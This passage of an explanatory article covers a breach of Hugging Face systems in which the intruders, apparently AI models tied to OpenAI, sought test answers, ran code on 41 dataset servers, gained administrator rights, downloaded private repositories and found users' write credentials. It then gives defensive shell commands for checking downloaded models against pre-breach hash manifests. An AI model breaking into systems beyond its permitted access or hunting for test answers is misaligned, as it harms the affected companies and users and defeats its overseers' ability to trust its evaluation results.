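Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The log allowed it to reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials involved. But Hugging Face also described the attack as "tens of thousands of automated actions", so the log may be incomplete, or one event could cover several actions.

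The intruders' aim is further evidence in Hugging Face's favour, because they wanted test answers and altering a popular model would not have helped them get any. OpenAI has also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models did on both companies' systems.

But the intruders had a great deal of access. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. A change made with one of those credentials would look like an ordinary update from the publisher and might not appear in the log of an intrusion into the servers.

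Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the campaign's stated length and its description of the datasets in the technical account it published on 27 July. Such corrections are normal in a large investigation and don't cast doubt on the statement about models. Widespread tampering seems very unlikely, but outsiders can't rule out changes to a few models based on Hugging Face's statement alone.

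### Comparing models from before and after the breach

A company can check the models it uses. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. If the company recorded a manifest before then, it can download the same revision again and compare:

```bash
env -u HF_ENDPOINT HF_HOME="$(mktemp -d)" \
  hf download example-org/summariser --revision "$COMMIT" --local-dir fresh
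rm -rf fresh/.cache
(cd fresh && find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | LC_ALL=C sort) > fresh.txt
diff manifest.txt fresh.txt
```

The first line makes the download come from the hub, since the proxy or the local cache would return the old copy. The machine therefore needs direct access to the hub. If `diff` prints nothing, the hub is serving the same files as before the breach. This doesn't rule out a change that somebody made and then reversed, so a team that downloaded a model during those days should compare that copy too.

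A model the company first downloaded after the breach has no earlier manifest. The company could ask another organisation for the hashes of an older copy, or verify the publisher's signature if there is one. It can also read the repository's history and ask the publisher about any commit made since 10 July, when the intruders found the users' credentials. This is practical for the ten or twenty models a company has in production, but not for everything in its cache.

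Hugging Face's statement covers public models, so a company that keeps private ones on the hub should compare them with its own copies. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

The statement doesn't mention the scan results that the hub attaches to models. There is no sign that the intruders changed these results, but a company whose proxy relies on them could run its own scanner on the models it admitted in July.
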